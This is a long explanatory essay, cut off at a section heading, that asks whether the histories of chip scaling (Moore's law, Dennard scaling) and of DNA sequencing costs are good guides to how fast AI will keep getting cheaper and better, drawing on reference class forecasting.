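# Are semiconductors and DNA sequencing a good guide to how fast AI will improve?

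## What does it mean to forecast AI from the history of other technologies?

Computer chips and DNA sequencing are two of the best-documented cases of rapid technological improvement, and people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often use them as precedents. A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries transistors, the switches that make up processors and memory. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every year. In 1975 he changed the figure to every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law. DNA sequencing means reading the order of the chemical bases in a piece of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) publishes estimates of the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, going back to 2001.

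People draw opposite lessons from semiconductors and DNA sequencing. Chipmakers kept doubling the transistor count for decades while experts repeatedly predicted that the doubling would soon end, so anyone with that history in mind will be slow to believe that AI is about to stall. Sequencing costs fell even faster, from about $95 million per genome in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a public copy of the NHGRI series. But the cost was already below $1,500 by late 2015, according to NHGRI, so it fell only about threefold in the last six or seven years of the series. People who reason from sequencing will therefore expect AI's rapid improvement to slow down too.

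People once compared DNA sequencing with semiconductors, as they now compare AI with both. "We have put Moore's law to shame," the physician Alan Guttmacher told a meeting of health educators in 2009 (November, 2018, *More than Moore's Mores*). NHGRI still draws a hypothetical Moore's law line on its graphs of sequencing costs, because it considers a technology that keeps up with that line to be doing very well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost at which any AI model reaches a set score on a benchmark, or standard test, and found that it falls 13-fold a year, four times faster than the cost of sequencing and six times faster than the cost of computing.

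These comparisons measure AI's progress against Moore's law, but they don't by themselves predict how AI will improve. AI may be improving faster than chips ever did and still stop improving next year. A forecast also requires the assumption that AI is similar enough to the older technologies for their later progress to be evidence about its own.

### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the reasoning behind that assumption. They distinguished singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first includes its author, style and plot, and the second includes how many copies novels usually sell. People rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable, so their plans often run late. A building is finished on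 time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and planners who think through the steps of the plan rarely give it enough weight. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking instead how long such projects usually take.

Forecasting from past cases, earlier called the external approach, is now usually called the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* argues that its opposite, the inside view, leads to over-optimistic forecasts because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. The past cases a forecaster consults are called the reference class.

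*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman saw this difference first-hand. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. The expert had known these figures when he made his own first estimate but had not used them.

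Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a method in which planners choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. Rail projects in his data cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and the forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

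The original procedure does not throw the inside view away. Kahneman and Tversky have the expert make an intuitive estimate and then pull it towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how predictable such outcomes are:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If ρ is zero, the publisher should use the average of 4,000.

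It is unclear whether reference class forecasting can carry over to AI. The method has its best record with projects that are new to their planners but common elsewhere, and Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He also concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. On that second point, Kahneman and Tversky argued that a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. But they also considered some questions essentially unique, such as when a cure for leukemia would be found, and forecasting AI looks more like forecasting that cure than forecasting a railway project. Even for the projects the method suits best, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues find in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about its validity and limits.

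Kahneman and Tversky also suggested getting around the uniqueness problem by changing the quantity being compared. The costs of developing two unrelated products have little in common, but the percentages by which they overrun their budgets can be compared. Technologies can be compared in the same way by their yearly rates of improvement. Nobody can say how many transistors equal one correct answer in a physics exam, but the number of transistors on a chip and the price of a correct answer both change by some percentage a year. This makes it possible to compare AI with chips and sequencing, though equal percentages need not mean equal progress.

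### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes. A novel is one of its author's books, one of the books on its topic and one of the season's hardcover novels, and each class may suggest different sales. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Philosophers usually treat this as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that the rival interpretations have versions of the same problem.

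The choice of historical comparison can determine a forecast for AI. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much cheaper a given AI task will be in ten years. If AI improves like chips, at one doubling every two years, the cost will fall 32-fold. If it improves like sequencing, the cost will fall roughly 360-fold at the average pace from 2001 to 2022, but only about fivefold at the pace since late 2015.

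*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, and the future of AI is an individual case. The choice is easy for a planned railway because many railways already exist, but even so, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a class as a matter of "both art and science".

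November calls chips and sequencing "two almost wholly different phenomena", but they are not independent, because faster computers helped speed up sequencing. AI runs on chips too. A forecaster who counts the two histories as separate pieces of evidence is to some extent counting the chip industry twice.

Semiconductors and DNA sequencing are only two cases, which is few for a reference class. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, a standard complaint about loose uses of the method, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) writes that an analogy is like a reference class but with lower standards, since it relies on fewer cases and weaker similarities. He noticed that people said "outside view" for all sorts of reasoning, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.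 He argues that this is harmful because studies of real forecasts support reference class forecasting, and people extend that credibility to methods that lack such support. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method instead.

Some readers thought that giving up the phrase went too far. One replied in a review that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to give those words up. Another saw a real difference behind the phrase's many uses, which is that arguments from the outside are based on patterns and arguments from the inside on mechanisms. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the phrase, but it doesn't justify the phrase's borrowed authority. The second reader agreed that the label had made one well-known argument about AI, based on the transitions to farming and then to industry, sound stronger than it was.

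By Kokotajlo's standard, comparing AI with chips and sequencing is an analogy. The distinction matters in practice because a study of private equity investments by Lovallo and colleagues (2012), cited in Collins's *The outside view*, found that an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Chips and sequencing are familiar because they improved so much. A few dozen technologies, chosen without regard to fame, would be much closer to what Kahneman and Tversky had in mind.

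Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do tolerably well, but a poor way to predict what it will learn to do next. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time, which includes no programming, mathematics or question answering. To predict abilities that AI does not have yet, Erdil would reason from mechanisms, such as the computing power of the human brain.

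### Exponential growth, S-curves and rates

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each equal period. If a machine does 1 unit of work per dollar and that figure doubles every year, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal multiples equal space, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On that scale, the same numbers form a straight line, and a cost that falls by a constant percentage forms a straight line that slopes down.

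Growth of this kind eventually meets some limit. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, slows at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling:

x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

L is the ceiling, x₀ is the starting value, and r is the growth rate when the value is far below the ceiling. Here is the same machine with and without a ceiling of 1,000 units.

| Year | Doubling every year | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
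|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

The columns differ by at most about 6% through year 6, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but by year 12 they differ by a factor of five.

Comparing technologies also requires a common measure of speed, such as the logarithmic rate, because one source gives a fold-change per year, another a percentage per quarter and a third a doubling time. If a quantity changes F-fold in a year, its yearly logarithmic rate is r = ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm, and its doubling time (for a cost, its halving time) is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI gives r = ln 13 = 2.56 and a halving time of 0.27 years, a little over three months. Roodman and Bye also state their result as a fall of 47% per quarter. That leaves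 53% of the price, so the quarterly rate is −ln 0.53 = 0.635 and the yearly rate is four times that, or 2.54, which matches 2.56 apart from rounding.

The table also includes a claim from a February 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which Willison (2025) quotes. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months for Moore's law.

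| Trend | Fold-change per year | Logarithmic rate per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, two-year version | 1.41 | 0.35 | 24 months |
| Moore's law, Altman's version | 1.59 | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Cost per genome, 2001–2022 average, from DataHub | 1.80 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Price of a given level of AI, Altman | 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Price of a given level of AI, Roodman and Bye | 13 | 2.56 | 3.2 months |

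Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to 1973. "Times faster" makes sense here only as a ratio of logarithmic rates. If AI becomes 13 times cheaper each year, its logarithmic rate is the natural log of 13, or 2.56. Dividing that by 54 gives 0.047, which means electricity's price fell by a little under 5% a year, a believable figure. Dividing 13 itself by 54 would give 0.24, which would mean electricity's price quadrupled every year.

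Rates of improvement are easy to compare incorrectly. DataHub reports that sequencing costs fell roughly 2,000 times faster than Moore's law between 2008 and 2012. But even in the steepest stretch of its data, from January to October 2008, the rate was only about five times that of Moore's law. The cost fell from about $3 million to $750,000, a logarithmic rate of 1.85 a year. The 2,000 figure seems to come from dividing the total improvement in sequencing, 190,000-fold, by the total for Moore's law, 100-fold. The 100 is also too low, since doubling every two years for two decades gives a 1,024-fold improvement.

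### Form, rate and duration

Someone who says that AI will improve like chips did may mean that it will improve exponentially, that it will improve at a particular rate, or that the improvement will last for a particular time. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another.

Semiconductors and DNA sequencing both improved rapidly and exponentially for years, which is mild evidence that AI could also sustain a long exponential run. But sequencing improved at different exponential rates in different periods, with a sharp drop in cost in 2008 and a much slower decline at the end of the record.

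Semiconductors and DNA sequencing are less informative about the rate of improvement. AI prices have been falling several times faster than prices in either technology did on average, and the obvious way to estimate AI's rate is from AI's own data. Kahneman and Tversky would still advise moving that estimate partway towards the average for similar technologies. The size of the adjustment depends on how well a technology's past rate predicts its later rate, and two cases are too few to tell.

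How long the trend lasts matters most, because AI is improving so fast. At 13-fold a year, the total is about 371,000-fold after five years, but only about 2,200-fold if the trend stops after three. A two-year error in the end date therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 169, while the same error about Moore's law would change it by a factor of two. Forecasters cannot get the end date directly from AI data, since the trend has not ended. They have to look at technologies whose trends did end or slow, and chips and sequencing differ most in how long their trends lasted.

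## How did semiconductors keep improving, and which of their trends broke?

Chips improved by several measures, which slowed down at different times. Clock speed levelled off more than twenty years ago, while the number of transistors in the largest chip packages is still growing at about its historical pace. How long the chip trend lasted therefore depends on the measure. For about three decades the choice of measure hardly mattered, because smaller transistors could be packed more densely, ran faster, cost less and used less power.

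### What Moore claimed

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

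The yearly doubling that Moore reported applied to this cheapest design. He saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number of components to 65,000 in 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that he drew his line through only five points, but he also had physical reasons for confidence. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to making chips without defects, and he pointed out that a smaller circuit can run faster while using the same power per unit of area.

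Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the growth since 1959 apart to see where it had come from.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device "cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| Total | about 64,000 | 16 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean packing components closer together, so that less of the chip went to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components from each other. Cleverness had contributed the most, but he thought it was nearly used up and could add at most another factor of four. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer. Those two sources had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, close to the two-year doubling he predicted for the end of the decade.

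Moore made this revision while the yearly doubling still fitted his data, so extrapolating the curve gave no reason to expect a slowdown. He predicted the slowdown by asking what had produced the growth and how much of that was left, which is the kind of inside-view reasoning that Kahneman and Tversky distrusted.

### Why shrinking improved everything at once

In a transistor, current flows through a channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

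If engineers shorten only the channel, the voltage on the drain begins to interfere with the gate's control. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM solved this problem in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) by shrinking the whole device. They divided every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor k. They also increased the concentration of the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties by a factor of k. The electric field depends on voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same in the smaller transistor.

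The current through the transistor also falls by k, and the other gains follow by arithmetic:

- **Density.** Each transistor is k times shorter and k times narrower, so k² times as many fit in the same area.
- **Capacitance.** The charge that a gate holds per volt is proportional to its area divided by the insulator's thickness. It changes by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k.
- **Speed.** Switching takes a time proportional to capacitance × voltage / current, which changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k. The clock can therefore run k times faster.
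- **Power per transistor.** Power is voltage × current, so it changes by 1/k × 1/k = 1/k².
- **Power per area.** There are k² times as many transistors and each uses 1/k² as much power, so the total does not change.

People call the last result Dennard scaling. In practice, it means that a chip with many more transistors is no harder to cool.

In a typical generation, engineers halved the area of a transistor, which makes k the square root of 2, or about 1.4. The new chip had twice as many transistors, ran 40% faster and gave off the same amount of heat. Each switching operation used k³, or 2.8, times less energy. With a new generation every two years, a chip's computing capacity at constant power would ideally double every 16 months. The real figure was close to that. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* puts the doubling time for the computing capacity of personal computers at 18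 months between 1975 and 2009, though their power use also rose.

Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe with k = 5. They started with a transistor of a then-common size, with a channel 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, and built a version with a 1-micrometre channel. When they scaled the graph axes by a factor of five, the electrical behaviour of the two devices nearly matched. The main difference was that charge moved about 10% less easily through the smaller device's more heavily treated silicon.

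Scaling down a chip makes its transistors faster but not its wires. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a scaled-down wire as it did to cross the original. Dennard and colleagues considered this a minor problem at the time but expected it to become significant at dimensions of about a micrometre.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

They also reported a property that does not scale at all, and it later ended the whole scheme. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. Below the threshold, the current falls by a factor of ten for every fixed step down in gate voltage. If S is the size of that step and V is the threshold voltage, then

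leakage ∝ 10^(−V/S)

S depends on temperature and stays the same when the transistor shrinks. At room temperature it cannot go below about 60 millivolts. Dennard and colleagues considered cooling the chip, but that would have upset the other scaling relationships, so they concluded that designers would have to accept the leakage. They worried about it mainly in memory chips that store each bit as a small electric charge, which can drain away.

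Leakage took about thirty years to become a general problem, and the formula explains the delay. If S is 100 millivolts, the larger transistor of 1974, which had a threshold of about 2 volts, had a leakage of 10⁻²⁰ of the current at the threshold. Halving the threshold to 1 volt multiplies the leakage by ten billion, to 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible. Halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies the leakage by only a hundred, but every idle transistor then leaks one percent of its threshold current, and a chip may have hundreds of millions of transistors.

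Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold. A transistor switches quickly only if its supply voltage is well above its threshold, so the supply voltage had to stop falling too. It fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt by the mid-2000s and has changed slowly since. Current also began to leak straight through the gate insulator, which had become only a few atoms thick. New materials helped reduce this leakage. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted in a post by the chip company Rambus, lists strained silicon, metal gates and gates that touch the channel on several sides among the inventions that have kept transistors improving. But he concedes that Dennard's simple rules are no longer enough.

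The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency. The table applies this to one generation, in which transistor area halves.

| Change after one generation | Voltage falls, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
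| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Once the voltage stopped falling, each generation of chips with a faster clock produced twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. Even at a constant clock speed, heat rose by 40% per generation, so designers also had to find circuits that used less power or leave parts of the chip idle.

The trend in clock speed broke most sharply. Clock speed rose from about 5 megahertz in the first IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years, and then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. At the old pace, it would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2020.

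Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the transistor count could not have kept doubling for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have melted. That is plausible for the years before 2005. But the count kept rising long after Dennard scaling ended, so designers evidently had other ways to deal with the heat, though these held back clock speed.

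### When each trend broke

Most of the recent evidence comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Its manufacturing generations, or nodes, include N5, which went into production in 2020, N3 (late 2022), N2 (late 2025) and A14 (due in 2028). These names are labels that no longer match the size of any particular part of the transistor, although they look like lengths of 5, 3, 2 and 1.4 nanometres.

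| Measure | When it slowed | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Early 2000s | Nearly flat |
| Energy efficiency | About 2005 | Doubles in 6 to 7 years |
| Size of a memory cell | By 2020 | Halves in about 26 years |
| Cost per transistor | About 2022, on one estimate | Flat or rising |
| Transistors per area | Gradually | Doubles in about 11 years |
| Transistors per processor | Gradually | Slower than a two-year doubling |
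| Transistors per package, largest chips | Not yet | Doubles in about 2 years |

**Energy efficiency** is still improving. A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, according to 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a report on a paper that TSMC will present on December 12. An ideal Dennard generation would have saved 65%. If A14 and N2 are three years apart, efficiency is doubling every six to seven years. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, gives a saving of 23% over N2P, an improved version of N2. These figures are for transistors, and a whole computer can improve faster if its designers use the transistors better. But *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the long-running growth in computing per unit of energy has begun to slow.

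**Memory cells** stalled more abruptly. Processors keep the data they are using in SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors per bit. An SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's N5 process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* reports that the first version of N3 made the cell only about 5% smaller, while logic, the circuits that compute, became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser. On the revised version, N3E, the cell was the same size as on N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) concluded that SRAM scaling had "completely collapsed" while logic remained more or less on its historical trend.

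The stall in SRAM scaling limits how much a whole chip can shrink. If half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM, moving to the first version of N3 shrinks the logic by about 39% but the whole chip by only about 22%.

Reports disagree about when the stall in SRAM scaling ends. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives N2 a cell of about 0.0175 square micrometres, which would mean the stall ended in 2025. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) describes a cell that has barely changed since N5 and expects the first real reduction, of nearly 20%, with A14. Both accounts arrive at a similar cell size. The A14 cell should be just under 0.017 square micrometres, so the cell will have shrunk by a fifth in eight years.

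The break in **cost per transistor** is harder to date because manufacturers rarely publish what they charge for a wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips. When density doubled, a wafer could cost 50% more and each transistor would still be 25% cheaper. If density rises by only 20%, the same price increase makes each transistor 25% more expensive. Patel and Ahmad (2022) judged that TSMC reached that point with N3, and declared Moore's law "dead in economic terms". This is one estimate for one company's node, but the shrinking gains in density make it believable.

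**Transistors per area** are rising by about 20% over the three years between TSMC's N2 and A14 processes, according to the company. At that rate, they double about every 11 years. N2 was only 15% denser than N3E.

The sources conflict most directly on **transistor counts**. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) uses data from 1975 to 2025 on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in computers. He compares each year's average and a line fitted to the whole period with a doubling every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Our World in Data describes a two-year doubling that has held for more than half a century.

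Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of chips. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives about 218 billion for 2024, and Nvidia's Blackwell B200, an AI chip announced that year, has 208 billion. The largest chips have therefore kept up with a two-year doubling. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a manufacturer can print, so much of the increase in transistors comes from extra area. Koomey's averages cover ordinary processors and are a better guide to the technology as a whole. His fitted line is weaker evidence than the yearly averages, because a single line through fifty years can show that the pace fell short of Moore's but not when it did.

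Whether Moore's law has ended depends on how it is defined. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and that version has probably ended. If cost is ignored, the doubling has slowed for ordinary processors but continues at the same pace for the largest packages. Many people also use the name for the general improvement of computers, which continued after the trend in clock speed broke around 2002.

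The time between new nodes is also increasing, as Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, says that developing a node like A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). New nodes also take time to bring in much revenue. N2 accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) and 8% in the third (杨, 2026, *台积电 2026 年第三季度净利润 7630.6 亿元新台币，同比增长 68.7%*). The N3 and N5 generations together still made up 61%.

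### How useful performance kept rising

When the clock stopped getting faster, chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one, provided that the software can divide the work between them. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence, then n cores speed it up by

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of a job can't be split among cores, 16 cores make the job 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Before 2005, old programs ran faster on each new chip without any changes. Afterwards, programmers often had to rewrite them to use the extra cores, and some jobs gained very little.

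Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, benefit greatly from parallel computing because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and thousands of small cores can work on different parts of a table at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had many small cores, because the pixels of an image can also be computed in parallel. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) partly credits the past decade's advances in AI to the growth of parallel computing, most of which data centres have bought as Nvidia GPUs.

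A specialised chip also wastes less energy. A general-purpose processor uses much of its power to fetch instructions, guess which will come next and keep track of them. Hennessy explains that specialised designs won because they apply one instruction to many numbers at once, do more arithmetic for each access to memory and need less control circuitry. They can also work with shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers.

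Like the cleverness in Moore's table, gains of this kind can run out. A designer who has already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more.

Packaging offers another way to add transistors. A lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can expose only a limited area at a time, called the reticle size. So manufacturers now make several chips and join them closely enough to work almost as one. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC is producing packages five times the reticle size and developing versions of 9 and 14 times. A14 will also let manufacturers stack chips with connections only 4.5 micrometres apart. Moore had already written in 1965 that it might prove "more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions".

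But a package with fourteen times as much silicon also costs more and uses more power, so packaging mostly doesn't give buyers what Dennard scaling did, which was more computing for the same energy and roughly the same money. *Media Monitor* similarly says that six of the largest data-centre operators are getting more performance by spending more, and are on track to spend over $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

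Anyone who uses chips as a precedent for AI has to account for this change. A forecaster in 2005 who understood transistor physics could have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising, but would have been wrong to predict that computers would stop getting faster, because engineers found other ways to improve performance. These methods helped some kinds of work much more than others, and they meant more work for programmers and higher electricity bills. The long run of improvement in computing is therefore stronger evidence that an industry can replace one source of progress with another than that any single source lasts.

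### Did the industry make Moore's law come true?

Moore's law may have lasted so long partly because the industry treated it as a target. Making a new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software, which come from different companies that must each start work years in advance. A company that finishes early can't sell its product until the others are ready, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. If they all expect the next generation in two years, they can all plan for that date, which makes them more likely to meet it. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule also has a strong reason to keep to it.

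There is good evidence that companies thought this way. Intel describes Moore's extrapolation as a guide for the industry, and the Computer History Museum describes technologists who took it as a challenge to produce the breakthroughs it required. For 25 years the industry also had a formal plan for developing chips, which Hennessy calls widely accepted. It became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

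It is less clear how much difference the target made. Intel, which Moore co-founded, has an interest in saying that it mattered. The dates also don't fit the claim that the target drove the trend from the start. By Hennessy's account, the roadmap ended about ten years ago, so it began in the early 1990s, three decades into the trend. Moore's first data points come from before he had published any prediction that others could follow.

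We can't tell from the end of the roadmap whether coordination had sustained the pace of improvement. The time between nodes has grown since the formal plan ended, as we would expect if coordination mattered. But Hennessy says that the roadmap ended because the task had become "too hard", and the same technical difficulties could have both ended the plan and slowed progress in chips.

Clock speed is better evidence of what a shared target can and can't do. Chipmakers competed on clock speed and advertised it, but it stopped rising when voltage stopped falling. A shared target could not reduce the current that transistors leak at room temperature. It could get many companies to spend money on the same problem at the same time, where physics allowed a solution. Both the spending and the number of researchers have had to grow. TSMC alone plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion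 for 2026.

The semiconductor industry has continued to set targets since the international roadmap ended. TSMC announces its nodes years ahead, and the Belgian research centre imec has a plan that runs to 2038. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes imec's plan as a redefinition of Moore's law that gives more weight to the size of standard circuit blocks, or cells.

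## Why did DNA sequencing overtake Moore's law, and why did it then stall?

Nearly everyone measures progress in DNA sequencing by NHGRI's estimate of the cost per genome, whereas progress in chips is measured in many ways. More than half of the halvings in that estimate came between October 2007 and July 2011. Soon afterwards, the cost hardly moved for three years. The NHGRI figures alone don't show whether the technology stopped improving or only its price stopped falling, and that matters to anyone who takes the stall as a warning about AI.

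### What NHGRI counted

NHGRI funded large sequencing centres and had them report how much they spent and how much DNA they read. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute wanted these figures to manage its programmes and had not planned the graph that became famous. It funded twelve centres in 2000 but only three from 2008 to 2015, so the steepest part of the graph is based on data from just three centres.

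According to NHGRI, the centres counted labour, chemicals, overheads, the computing needed to produce the data, and the price of machines, spread over three years. They left out quality control, the development of new methods, and all later analysis, such as working out where a person's DNA differs from other people's and what those differences mean.

The cost per genome is a calculated figure:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

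A human genome has about 3,000 million bases. Sequencing machines make mistakes and read fragments from random places, so a lab has to read the whole genome several times. Coverage is the average number of times each base is read. To estimate the cost of a human genome, NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for the older method and, from April 2008, 30 for the newer one. In October 2005 a million bases cost $767, so the estimate was 767 × 3,000 × 6, or $13.8 million. The centres were working on animals at the time. The dog genome, which is about as large as ours and came out that year, cost some $30 million. That was more than the estimate because the project ran for several years and prices were higher when it began.

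The series ends in May 2022, and its last two quarterly figures rest on little data. In each of those quarters the centres produced only enough sequence for about 23 genomes, compared with 18,000 in the busiest quarter of 2019. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will publish a single successor, since laboratories now use different machines for different purposes. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, so the real cost fell a little faster than they show. The difference matters mainly in the years when the cost fell slowly.

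### From one fragment at a time to millions

The figures up to late 2007 are for Sanger sequencing. In this method, an enzyme copies a fragment of DNA many times in a mixture that contains some altered bases, and a copy stops growing when the enzyme adds one. This produces copies of every length, each with a dye at its end that identifies the last base. The machine pulls the copies through a gel. Shorter copies move faster, so the order in which the colours reach the detector gives the order of the bases. One run through the gel reads 500 to 600 bases.

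This method is accurate, but every fragment needs its own reaction and its own path through the gel. Engineers replaced slabs of gel with thin tubes called capillaries and automated much of the work, and the cost of sequencing halved every 19.5 months, already somewhat faster than Moore's law. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* attributes the falling cost mainly to better machines, but also to economies of scale and many small savings that the sequencing centres found.

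The newer machines read a huge number of DNA fragments at once. In the version that came to dominate, a technician cuts the DNA into short fragments and fixes them to a glass surface, where an enzyme copies each fragment into a cluster large enough for a camera to detect. The machine washes the surface with all four bases, each carrying a dye of its own colour and a chemical block that lets only one base attach at a time. The camera then photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster gives the next base of that fragment. The machine removes the dyes and blocks and repeats the process, so after 100 rounds it has read 100 bases from every fragment.

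One wash and one set of photographs therefore serve every fragment on the surface. For example, a machine with 96 capillaries that reads 550 bases in each gets about 53,000 bases from a run. A surface with 100 million clusters, read for 75 rounds, gives 7.5 billion, or about 140,000 times as many. The second run takes days and costs much more, but nowhere near 140,000 times as much. Engineers could also raise output by packing the clusters closer together, much as chipmakers did with transistors. Science News' *The gene sequencing future is here* reports that the change raised a machine's output from about 10,000 bases a day to more than a billion.

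Short pieces are harder to put in order, so coverage had to rise from 6-fold to 30-fold. A lab also needs a reference genome to match them against, and NHGRI's estimates from 2008 onwards assume that it has one. Part of the saving in 2008 came from using this reference, since matching pieces to a known sequence takes less work than assembling a genome from scratch. The cheap genomes therefore depended on the first one, from the $2.7 billion Human Genome Project.

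### Four periods

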